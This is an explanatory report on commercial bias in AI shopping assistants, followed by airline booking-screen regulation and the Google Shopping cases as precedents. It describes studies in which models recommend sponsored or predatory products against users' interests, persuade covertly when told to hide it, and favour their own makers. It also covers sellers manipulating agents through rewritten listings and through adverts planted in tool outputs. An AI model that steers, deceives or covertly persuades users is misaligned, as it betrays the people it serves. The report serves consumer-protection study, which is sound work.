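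Wu and colleagues also wanted to know what the models were weighing. They told each model the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), then fitted an equation to its choices. Let c<sub>s</sub> and c<sub>n</sub> be the prices of the sponsored and the ordinary flight, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The chance of recommending the sponsored flight is

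P = σ(α + β(c<sub>n</sub> − c<sub>s</sub>)/w + γ·r·c<sub>s</sub>)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The term α is the model's starting lean towards the sponsor, β is the weight it puts on the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and γ is the weight it puts on the company's commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, β came out at 2.57 and γ at 0.01. Almost all models had a moderate or strong starting lean, and most responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was patchy. So most of them seem to have followed the suggestion without pursuing the company's revenue. The evidence for this is weaker for models that nearly always chose the sponsor, since a higher commission could hardly raise their rate.

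The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer, averaging 64% when the user's message hinted at a well-paid job and 49% when the user seemed poor. This is defensible if wealthy travellers barely notice the extra cost, but nobody had asked them whether they minded it. That defence doesn't cover some models' recommendations to poorer users. When a poorer user couldn't afford either flight, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on still recommended the sponsored one 93% of the time.

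Telling the models to act only for the customer made most of them recommend the sponsored flight less often, though it often only partly corrected the bias. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every extra instruction, including that one, and often in more than 90% of cases. A maker could therefore tell its assistant to serve only the customer and still have it favour sponsors, so a conduct rule has to require measuring recommendations as well as inspecting instructions.

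Users can sometimes undo the slant themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reran part of the work on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Adding a request of a sentence or two (about thirty tokens) cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on the open models and to zero on the OpenAI ones. But users must know to add the request, and it did not stop the models from promoting harmful products. The OpenAI models promoted a predatory sponsored product in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

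These experiments tested only models from 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced, and tried to influence them only through the prompt. The flights also differed only in price. A real traveller may prefer a more expensive flight because it leaves at a convenient time, and a test based on price can't show whether an assistant recommends a flight for reasons like that or to favour a sponsor.

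A maker's ordinary quality checks might not reveal the slant either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment, found that prompting a chatbot to work adverts into its replies lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%.

### What an instructed model does to buyers

Studies with simulated travellers can't show whether people would follow the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude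 Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

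The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded participants when firmly instructed to do so. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models vary a great deal in how readily they act on a gentle suggestion.

The labels had little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues had sized the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, and the two groups took part some weeks apart. Labels may still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely, at least when the label appears beside a book that the model is actively recommending.

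The transcripts suggest that labelling sponsored books is a poor defence against slant, because the label doesn't tell readers that the model treated the other books less favourably. Models praised the sponsored books and described them in 67 more words on average, but the strongest predictors of the choice were the caveats and perfunctory descriptions they gave the other books. Outright invention was rare, and only three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest. These findings are correlations, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation, but they fit the worry that slant works by omission.

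It is less clear whether the participants lost anything. Afterwards each could keep the book or take a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. By this measure, people the model had steered valued their choice as much as people who had chosen from a search page. After the researchers explained the promotion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from a list of well-liked titles costing $10 or less, so participants had little to lose by being steered to one. The same persuasion could do more harm if it steered people to a loan or to a flight at nearly double the price. The experiment also covered only one session and one kind of product, and real advertisers could tailor their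 persuasion to the buyer, which Salvi and colleagues expect would make it stronger.

### Would separation remove the instruction?

Salvi and colleagues suggest that protecting consumers may require separating recommendations from commercial objectives. They did not test this, but the two experiments give some idea of what it would achieve. Putting sponsored books first in the chat, without telling the model to push them, raised the share of people who chose one by a statistically insignificant 4.4 percentage points over the search page. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points. A firewall like OpenAI's, which keeps the answering model from knowing which advert will appear, blocks the kind of instruction that had the large effect.

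The barrier has to cover the whole conversation, though. In Li's test of slanted questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product more often even though it had no information about which product was sponsored. The effect was about the same size when Li replaced the recommender's language model with a fixed statistical rule. A firewall around the recommender alone would therefore have failed. A conduct rule might have done better, since asking a second, neutral question in the doubtful cases removed almost all of the simulated shoppers' loss.

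A further difficulty is that the company giving the instruction in these experiments was not the model's maker. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, it was a travel business using another company's model. If the law made every maker sell its shops, advert networks and travel sites, any of those businesses could still license a model from its former owner and add a sentence about preferred airlines to the hidden instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore want websites, as well as model providers, to be held responsible for what their chatbots do.

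Separation works best against instructions to favour a product when the maker both runs the assistant and owns the product. When a sponsor pays for the instruction, the matching remedy is to ban the payment. On the evidence above, it would be unwise to leave such instructions in place and trust the model to resist them.

### Habits from training

Some bias appears without any sponsor or instruction. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 differently worded questions. Other models scored how favourable each reply was to the company in the story. Because some stories are worse than others and some models are more favourable to every company, the analysis subtracted both effects to measure how much more favourable models were to their own makers.

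On a scale where 1 would mean total favour for the maker and total disfavour for everyone else, models' extra kindness towards their own makers came to 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no reliable sign of it for Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the more extreme replies, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant about the relationship with the company. Most replies were far subtler. A shift of 0.04 can't be seen in any single answer, and finding it took a large statistical comparison.

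The experiment can't show where the habit came from. A company might train it in deliberately, or produce it by accident, for instance by training on employees' writing about their employer. Finke and Casper also raise the possibility that a model comes to protect its maker's reputation without anyone intending it. Anthropic's published principles for Claude are consistent with either of the first two explanations, since they ask Claude to be quite cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation but also state that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial, which may be progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising a test. In at least 23 replies, two recent Claude models raised the possibility of a test, typically when a story had broken after their training data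 ended.

Separating the maker from its commercial businesses would leave this bias unchanged. Anthropic sells no adverts and runs no shop, yet the estimate for its models is slightly above that for OpenAI's, although the margins of error overlap. Even an assistant company that owned nothing else would still have a reputation to protect. Finke and Casper suggest that makers commit publicly to impartiality about themselves and train models to disclose the conflict. This is a conduct rule that outsiders can check by repeating the experiment. Finke and Casper did not test whether a model recommends its maker's products over rivals', the form of self-preferencing that matters most for shopping, but their design could naturally be extended to do so.

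In another experiment, a "Sponsored" label made models less likely to pick a product, which works in the user's favour. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked three models to pick one for a typical buyer. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges over hundreds of trials in each of eight product categories, so they could isolate the effect of each. The label multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 picking an item by 0.78, which would lower a 10% share of picks to 8.0%. The same share would fall to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

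The same agents strongly favoured items the shop endorsed. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, raised the same 10% share to 19.9% for GPT-4.1, 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 picked an item 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An advertiser who pays for a top position may therefore still benefit overall, despite the label. And if the shop gives the badge to its own brand, even an independent company's agent will pass that favouritism on to its user. Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. Also telling them to put price first weakened the badge's effect but didn't remove the advantage of a good position.

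These quirks make any neutrality rule harder to enforce, because agents make mistakes even when nobody has paid to influence them. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top one. So recommending a worse product doesn't prove that an assistant is steering users, and test results may no longer hold after a model is updated.

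The distrust of sponsored items may also depend on which party the model is told to serve. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied this for a shopping agent. *Ads for Agents* (2026), by Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, reports that the penalty for a "Sponsored" label weakened when the hidden instructions said the agent was acting for a booking platform. If that holds up, telling the agent that it acts for the user is an easy protection, though GPT-5.1's response to Wu and colleagues' customer-first instruction is a reason not to rely on it.

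General-purpose assistants also seem not to push sales by default. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched past conversations with OpenAI's models for requests such as "which should I buy". Of 279 first replies, 63 contained wording that recommended something, and none contained a phrase pushing a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Replies to a stricter sample of 56 explicit buying requests contained no such phrases either. Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5 Nano five invented shopping scenarios, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step in all five cases and the general assistant in two, but each picked the right product cleanly in only three.

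This evidence is modest. Counting phrases misses persuasion that uses other words, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before ChatGPT carried adverts. Tannenbaum also works for a company with an interest in specialised sales agents. Still, the evidence suggests that models don't push sales by default, but that an instruction can easily make them do so.

### Manipulation by outside sellers

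Sellers don't have to pay the maker to influence an assistant, because the assistant reads what they write. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model one product's listing and its rivals' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but some of the others had large effects. A mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points of GPT-4.1's choices, and a phone cover gained 23.6 points of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A single rewrite gained between 2.7 and 5.6 points on average, depending on the shopping agent. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) planted misleading cues in options that were known to be worse, and capable models then passed over the best option in recruitment and academic tasks as well as shopping.

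Adverts can also reach a model through the tools it uses. Many agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a model request, say, product listings or hotel prices from a server. Whatever the server returns goes into the text that the model reads. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public servers of this kind and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. When the researchers queried servers themselves, 226 returned adverts. This is evidence of advertising in services already running on the internet, though it describes a small part of the market.

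Only 9.3% of the 6,499 adverts that the researchers examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had no disclosure of any kind. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination. Asking how to buy something produced quite different links from asking about the same subject in general, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same. In about half of the servers that returned adverts, the operator had placed them itself, mostly as links that pay a commission on sales. If Allouah and colleagues are right that agents penalise labelled items, operators have a motive to leave labels off.

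Even a proper label reaches the model as text in its input, so the user sees it only if the model includes it in its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often models do this. They propose a standard field for each paid item that gives the advertiser, the reason for showing the item, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The user's software could display this field whatever the model wrote.

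Structural separation would not prevent this tampering, because it comes from companies that the maker neither owns nor takes money from. An independent assistant reads the same listings and calls the same tools. Owning an advertising business might even give a maker more reason to stop the tampering. Any maker has a reason to keep users from being cheated, but one that sells adverts, unlike one funded by subscriptions, also loses money when sellers get the same influence free. Suitable remedies are technical defences, disclosure standards for tools, and the ordinary law against deceptive selling.

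### What the products on the market do

Most of these experiments reached models through an API, which makers sell to software developers, and supplied their own instructions, shop or travel site. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the API represents the assistants that the public uses. In September 2026 the researchers sent 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second later, to the matching APIs. For the same question, ChatGPT's website and API shared on average only 12.0% of the web domains they cited, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. The researchers had to guess which model the ChatGPT website was running, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, results from an API can't simply be assumed to hold for the app.

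The websites also differed in how they worded recommendations. When an answer recommended something, ChatGPT stated a personal preference ("my pick would be…") in 79% of cases, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called some product the best in 73% of cases, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Nobody has shown that payment caused these differences, but a single confident pick would make any slant harder to spot.

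Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured the overlap between the products named in two answers to the same question. They did not test for sponsor bias, but their results show how hard that would be. They divided the number of products in both answers by the number in either, so if each answer names three pairs of headphones and they share one, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. ChatGPT's average was 0.178, Gemini's 0.287 and AI Overviews' 0.421, though inconsistent product names make these figures slightly too low. ChatGPT's answers overlapped with each other about as little as they did with Google's. A headphone brand that starts advertising on Monday and appears in ChatGPT's answer on Tuesday might therefore have appeared anyway. An auditor would need to repeat requests many times through the public product, with and without the advertiser.

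Laboratory experiments give strong evidence that models can be turned against their users, but there is little evidence that this has happened with the main consumer assistants. Companies' own records would help show whether it has. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The designation subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and gives researchers a way to get access to its data.

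## Airline booking screens: display rules from 1984, then separate ownership

Companies' own records did reveal steering in an earlier case, the computer reservation systems that travel agents used to look up and book flights. American Airlines built Sabre with IBM to handle its own bookings, and United Airlines built Apollo. From the mid-1970s the airlines offered these systems to travel agencies, so that an agent could search many airlines' flights on one screen. Rezendes, of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told Congress that Sabre had 43% of the market and Apollo 32% (*Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, 1988). In Dallas, where American had a hub, Sabre had 91%.

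The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) explains that a screen showed only about seven lines of flights, so every system had to choose which flights to show and in what order. Agents booked the first flight on the list more often than any other. It was often the best one, but the airlines knew that position alone brought in bookings. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides* (1999) cites an industry source who said that agents made 85% of their sales from the first screen.

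Before 1984, the airlines that owned the booking systems listed their own flights first, even when a rival's flight was cheaper or more direct, and left out some rival services and fares. They also traded prominent positions for help selling their systems. GAO's *Airline Ticketing* (2003) reports that in the early 1980s an airline could get lower fees and a more prominent place on the screen by promoting the owner's system to travel agencies in its home cities.

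GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) cites a 1983 analysis for United, which concluded that United's revenue rose by 13% when an agency used United's Apollo system instead of another airline's. United later argued that about half of this was revenue it had merely avoided losing to a competitor's system.

Travel agents had a professional interest in finding the right flight, but they were short of time and seldom searched several screens. Travellers never saw the screen and heard only the agent's recommendation. A traveller on a worse flight would probably assume the better one was full.

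### What the 1984 rules banned

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. They barred booking systems from using an airline's identity to select or order flights on their main displays, a neutrality rule much like the one the EU now applies to Google's flight and hotel results. The rules also required the systems to consider a minimum number of connecting airports, so that an owner couldn't hide rivals' routes by ignoring their hubs, and to charge every airline the same fee for the same service.

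The Board did not change who owned the systems. Owners could still choose their own ranking criteria, sell adverts on the screens and set the fees, and travel agencies could rearrange the list with their own software.

GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) reports that the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, and the Justice Department both found that bias in the order of flights had virtually disappeared under the rule. But the airlines that owned the systems still sold more tickets than they would have without them. By their own estimates, the systems raised their airline revenue by 9% to 24% before the rules and by 9% to 15% afterwards.

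The Department of Transportation's own estimate of the advantage after the rules was 12% to 40%, a range too wide to show how much the rules had reduced it. Some of the advantage may not have come from bias. American ran so many of the flights in Dallas that an agent there had good reason both to choose Sabre and to book American, and an estimate that didn't fully allow for this would overstate the system's effect.

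### How owners got round a neutral ranking

The 1984 ban covered only a system's main display, so some owners built biased secondary displays. The Department first persuaded them to stop, then banned the practice in 1992.

Criteria that looked neutral caused more trouble. In the mid-1990s Apollo's ranking relied heavily on displacement time, the gap between the departure time a traveller asked for and the flight's departure time. If a traveller asks to leave at 9:00, a connecting service that leaves at 9:00 and lands at 14:00 has a displacement of zero. A one-stop flight that leaves at 10:00 and lands at 13:30 has a displacement of an hour, so it ranks lower although it is 90 minutes quicker. Apollo's main American owners, United and US Airways, ran hub networks with many connecting services, whereas Alaska Airlines had more one-stop flights. Between Seattle and Burbank, Apollo could list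 Alaska's one-stop flight well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated its loss at $15 million a year.

Frontier Airlines complained about a different criterion, Apollo's preference for connections on a single airline. Apollo counted a commuter airline's turboprops as United flights because they carried United's code, so in Denver it listed Frontier's jets below the turboprops for anyone changing to a United flight. The Department responded to the two complaints in 1997, thirteen years after the original ban, by requiring each system to offer one display without the single-airline preference. Every display also had to either give real weight to total journey time or rank single-plane flights above connections. But the Department put off a broader rule that any ranking must reflect what travellers want, and it had earlier doubted that there was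 a single best order.

An assistant's maker that owned warehouses could use the same trick, giving next-day delivery great weight for every seller and still putting its own headphones first. Alaska at least had a stable list to complain about, since flights have fixed times and anyone with a terminal could repeat the search. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to the same shopping question have few products in common from one attempt to the next.

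### Bias behind the screen

Sabre and Apollo also favored their owners in ways other than the order of flights. American's and United's internal reservation systems ran on the same computers as Sabre and Apollo, so the main screen generally showed the actual number of seats left on the owner's flights. For other airlines, it usually showed only a 4, meaning seats were available, or a 0. An agent got a seat assignment on the owner's flight immediately but could wait minutes or hours for one on a rival's. In some functions, if the agent didn't type an airline's code, the system used the owner's.

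Rival airlines told GAO that these small differences added up, because agents came to trust the information about the owner more. United and American thought the effect was minimal. The Department also suspected a "halo effect", in which an agency favoured an airline because of their continuing business relationship. Airlines had also alleged that owners loaded rivals' fares and schedules incorrectly, which no ranking rule would have revealed.

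One proposed remedy was "dehosting", a kind of functional separation that meant moving the owner's internal reservation system out of the shared one. Two bills in Congress would have required it, and two others would have made the airlines sell their systems. GAO recommended neither in 1992, because nobody had usable data on how unreliable the links to other airlines were or what dehosting would cost. It wanted a conduct rule requiring the systems to remove any difference between airlines that they could fix without dehosting. Dehosting also might not have ended the bias. System One, a smaller system, hosted no airline's internal reservations, but its programmers still served the interests of its owner, Continental, and its defaults favoured that airline.

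The equal-fee rule had a similar weakness. United and American complied by setting a single fee for every airline, which for many was a steep increase. The Department later found that the two largest systems charged about double their cost per booking, even after allowing for a reasonable profit, and collected over half a billion dollars a year from other airlines as a result. Airlines could hardly refuse to pay. Continental stopped paying PARS, one of the smaller systems, for six weeks in 1984 and, by its own account, lost so much revenue that it had to resume paying. Neutral ranking protected travellers' choice of flight but did not limit the charge for appearing in the list, which airlines could pass on in fares.

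### Europe's rules for parent carriers

The European Community adopted its own code of conduct for reservation systems in 1989 (Council Regulation 2299/89), and the EU replaced it in 2009 with Regulation 80/2009. Both required a neutral main display and placed extra duties on "parent carriers", meaning airlines with a controlling or influential stake in a system.

An airline that owned a booking system had to give competing systems the same information on schedules, fares and seats as it gave its own, and just as promptly. It had to accept bookings made through them on equal terms, and it could not tie a travel agent's commission to using its own system. A 1993 amendment also required the systems to keep their booking service clearly separate from any airline's private systems, though they could do so in software. The United States had a similar rule, under which an airline that owned 5%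 or more of one system had to participate in competing systems at the same level.

These duties dealt with a problem that a neutral screen can't solve, because an airline could display flights fairly on its own system and still withhold its cheapest fares from other systems. They also suggest a way to settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. A parent-carrier rule for shops would let Amazon keep its own assistant, provided it gave outside assistants the same prices, stock information and means of ordering.

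### Why the airlines' exit ended the American rules

No U.S. law required the airlines to sell their booking systems. American's parent company made Sabre a separate legal entity in July 1996, sold shares to the public that October, and later gave up its remaining shares. Galileo, the company that ran Apollo, went public in 1997 and was acquired in 2001. Three airlines sold Worldspan, the last airline-owned U.S. system, to two private investment firms in June 2003. By then, Amadeus was the only one of the four systems operating in the United States with any airline owners. Air France, Iberia and Lufthansa held stakes in it.

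The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of its rules expire on 31 January 2004. The main reason for the rules had been that airlines controlled the reservation systems, and they no longer did. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, which gave them bargaining power. The Justice Department supported the change on the assumption that airlines had sold the systems permanently, and it wanted the authorities to examine closely any attempt by them to buy back in.

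Separating ownership removed the systems' reason to favor one particular airline, and with it the need for most of the rules. It is unclear how much the separation improved the screens, because the display rule had already removed most of the visible bias before any owner sold. After the sales, the systems could still rank flights and had the opportunity to charge for it. Sabre, by then independent, argued in the 2004 rulemaking that systems should be free to sell airlines better positions, as did Amadeus. The Department took this as good evidence that biased displays still affected bookings, since airlines would not pay for them otherwise. It kept the ban on biased displays for six more months, until 31 July, and expected that agents would soon find it easy to check other sources online. In a 2001 survey, however, only 13% of travel agents with internet access often used it to look for lower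 fares.

The United States later adopted a weaker display rule. *Electronic Airline Information Systems*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits undisclosed bias and specifies what a company must disclose about a biased display.

Airline ownership didn't always lead to biased displays either. Five large airlines owned Orbitz, an online travel agency that promised unbiased displays, and the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that it kept the promise. Orbitz was a new business trying to win customers from established agencies, and its owners competed with one another. Apollo also had several airline owners, but its main U.S. owners gained from the same ranking.

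### Payments to the people reading the screen

Independent systems still needed travel agents, so they paid agencies to use them. Between 1996 and 2001 the fees that systems charged airlines rose by nearly 31%, while their payments to agencies rose by more than 500% on average. By 2002 an airline paid about $11 in booking fees on a typical ticket, and the system passed $1 to $1.50 per booking to the agency. Sixty per cent of agencies had received a signing bonus. These payments gave agents a reason to prefer one system over another and helped keep booking fees high, but they didn't favour a particular airline.

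Airlines paid travel agents directly to favour their flights, through "overrides", extra commissions for meeting sales targets. Overrides developed after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and mattered more to agencies once airlines began cutting ordinary commissions in 1995. In one airline's scheme, an agency that reached a higher target earned the higher rate on all its sales for the period. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 2% at $1 million, an agency with $990,000 of sales would earn $9,900 and one with $1,010,000 would earn $20,200. The extra $20,000 of tickets would bring in $10,300. An agency near its target therefore had a strong reason to book more passengers on that airline, even if another suited them better.

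In a 1998 survey cited by the Inspector General, 52% of domestic agencies had received overrides the year before, and 69% of those, or a little over a third of all agencies, said they usually or sometimes booked a particular airline to earn them. Agents at most of the largest agencies estimated that customers left the choice to them about a quarter of the time, and that overrides then tended to break ties. Some agencies used software that rearranged the neutral display to show only the preferred airline's seats at first, so an employee could truthfully tell a customer, "it's the only one showing on my screen". The display rules didn't apply to agencies because the Department thought competition between them would deter bad advice.

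Neither the neutral display rules nor the sale of the booking systems addressed this conflict, because both dealt with the company that ran the system, while the money went to the travel agent using it. How much harm it did is uncertain. The Inspector General found no direct evidence that agencies had misled customers, and the Justice Department ended an investigation in 1996 without showing harm to competition. But the contracts were secret. Of ten airlines that the Inspector General asked about them, six provided nothing, and one contract let the airline cancel if outsiders learned its terms.

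The Inspector General recommended telling customers about overrides, but considered it too intrusive to ban overrides or to ban all payments from airlines to agents. The broader ban would have left travellers to pay for advice and made the agent a buyer's representative. The market moved only partly in that direction. Airlines dropped their standard commissions but kept the incentive ones, and agencies began charging customers a fee. A traveller could then pay an agent for advice while an airline was paying the same agent to influence that advice.

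## Google Shopping and the search bias cases

In November 2009 Foundem, a British price-comparison website, complained to the European Commission that Google was pushing comparison websites down its search results while promoting its own comparison service. The alleged bias was much like the one rival airlines had met on booking screens. A comparison website lists what different shops charge for the same product and earns money when visitors click through to a shop, so it depends on visitors. A large share of them came from Google, which handled more than 90% of general searches in most European countries. Other companies soon complained too, including Microsoft, which had a competing search engine.

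Google entered this business in Europe in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which it later renamed Google Product Search and then Google Shopping. The service did badly at first. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced the outcome of the case, quotes the statement "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document. From 2008, when people in Europe searched for a product, Google showed results from its own service in an illustrated box at or near the top of the page. Its formula for ranking ordinary results also contained criteria that pushed rival comparison websites down, and Google did not apply the formula to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

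Few people look past the first page of search results. The top result received about 35% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Relevance explains only part of this gap, because a top result lost about half its clicks when it moved to third place. Certain comparison websites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in Britain and up to 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's own comparison service grew 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany, though presumably from a small base.

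Google had been open about putting its own services first. *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, by Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, quotes a 2007 talk by Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, about the company's finance page. She said it "seems only fair" to put Google's link first, since Google did all the work for the search page.

### Why the American case closed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the same conduct and closed that part of its case in January 2013. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), the FTC accepted much of the complainants' account. It agreed that Google had moved all but one or two comparison websites off the first page of results for shopping searches, and that the sites it moved had lost a lot of traffic.

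The agency then asked whether Google had done this mainly to exclude competitors or mainly to improve its results. It found that Google usually tested how its own boxes affected the quality of the page, and made them less prominent when users were worse off. Click data suggested that users had benefited, and other search engines had made similar changes. Even the demotions had a plausible defence, because they made room on the first page for shops' own websites. The FTC did not want to second-guess a company's product design where ample evidence supported a legitimate reason for it.

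Google promised to stop some other practices, such as copying competitors' content into its own services. But the agency declined to impose a general duty on Google to present results neutrally, as Srinivasan notes in a post about AI assistants. The later American monopoly cases against Google mainly concerned other conduct.

In 2015 the agency accidentally released part of a staff report to the Wall Street Journal. It showed that Google had deliberately demoted specialised competitors, or refused to show links to them, in commercially valuable categories. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen* responded that the report was only a fraction of the record and that all five commissioners had seen no legal basis for a case about search. Politico published more leaked documents in 2021 and reported that the agency's lawyers had been keen to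 sue but its economists had not.

The FTC asked whether people got a better page, which is close to what a user would ask about an assistant. But the agency accepted a plausible improvement, and an assistant's maker could nearly always offer one. If an assistant recommends its maker's own headphones, the maker can cite faster delivery or easier returns, perhaps sincerely.

### The European test

The European Commission almost settled as well. In April 2013 Google offered to label its own specialised results and show links to three rivals nearby. In its last offer, in February 2014, Google proposed displaying three rivals in a format comparable to its own, but they would have had to bid for the places. The Commission accepted, rivals objected, and the deal collapsed that September. Under a new competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission brought formal charges in 2015. In June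 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in 13 countries.

Google appealed twice and lost both times on the main point. EU law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to hinder competition by means other than "competition on the merits", which roughly means offering something better or cheaper. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court largely dismisses Google's action* (2021) explains that Google's conduct fell outside this because comparison websites relied heavily on visitors from Google, users typically concentrated on the first few results, and the websites could not effectively replace lost visitors by buying adverts or making mobile apps.

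The court also found that even a more relevant result from a rival could never get the same position and display as one from Google's own service. Google was therefore favouring its own service over others, "rather than a better result over another result". The court considered this odd in a general search engine, whose value depends on its openness to outside sources.

Google's main defence, which had succeeded in Washington, was that the box and the ranking criteria made search better. The General Court accepted that they might have been improvements, but held that this did not justify treating rivals' results differently. It also rejected Google's claim that technical constraints prevented equal treatment. The court did not require proof that rivals had left the market, because conduct capable of restricting competition was enough. But it annulled the finding that Google had also harmed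 competition among general search engines, for lack of proof of even a potential effect.

According to *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, competition lawyers argued throughout the fourteen years of proceedings about whether to apply the stricter test from Bronner, a 1998 judgment. Bronner limits when a dominant company must let competitors use its facilities, for instance by requiring that they cannot do without those facilities. Google said that rivals were in effect demanding access to its results page. The General Court answered that Bronner did not apply because Google had not refused rivals access but had treated them worse than itself.

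The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) confirms this result. The judges upheld the fine because of the characteristics of this market and the specific circumstances of the case, but a dominant company does not break the law merely by favoring its own products over its competitors'.

Like Khan's remedy, this law reaches only dominant companies, so it would not cover a small assistant that favoured its maker's products. The test is more useful for defining unequal treatment, because a regulator can ask whether a rival's product could ever have received the same place as the maker's own, without proving which product was better.

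### A separate bidder for places in the box

The Commission ordered Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display rival comparison services as it used for its own. It let Google decide how to comply, but gave it 90 days to do so. After that, Google risked penalties of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover, or more than $12 million a day, according to Fox Business' *Google Rolls Out Search, Shopping Ad Changes In Europe*.

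Google divided its shopping business rather than remove the box or let rivals fill boxes of their own. Hausfeld's *Antitrust remedies in digital markets* describes the change. Until then, Google Shopping had consisted of both the box on the results page and a separate comparison website. Google put the two into different business units. The website went to a unit called Google Shopping Europe, which also bids for places in the box on behalf of shops. Rival comparison services could bid for places too.

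A purchase of headphones would run like this:

1. A shop gives its product list to a comparison service, which may be Google Shopping Europe or a rival.
2. The service uploads the list to Google's product index and bids an amount per click.
3. Somebody searches for headphones. Google's software matches the search with offers in the index and picks the winning bids, without regard to which service placed them.
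4. The box shows a picture of the headphones, the price and the shop, with a small link underneath naming the comparison service.
5. A click on the picture takes the user straight to the shop, and the comparison service pays Google.

Google promised to run the new unit as a stand-alone business that would bid at arm's length and make a profit, so that it could not win places by bidding at a loss. A spokesman told Fortune (2017) that the unit would operate "as if it were a separate business". The promised functional separation was limited to the unit's accounts and bidding, and Google still ran the auction and the index and designed the box. The auction also resembled the offer the Commission had accepted and then dropped in 2014.

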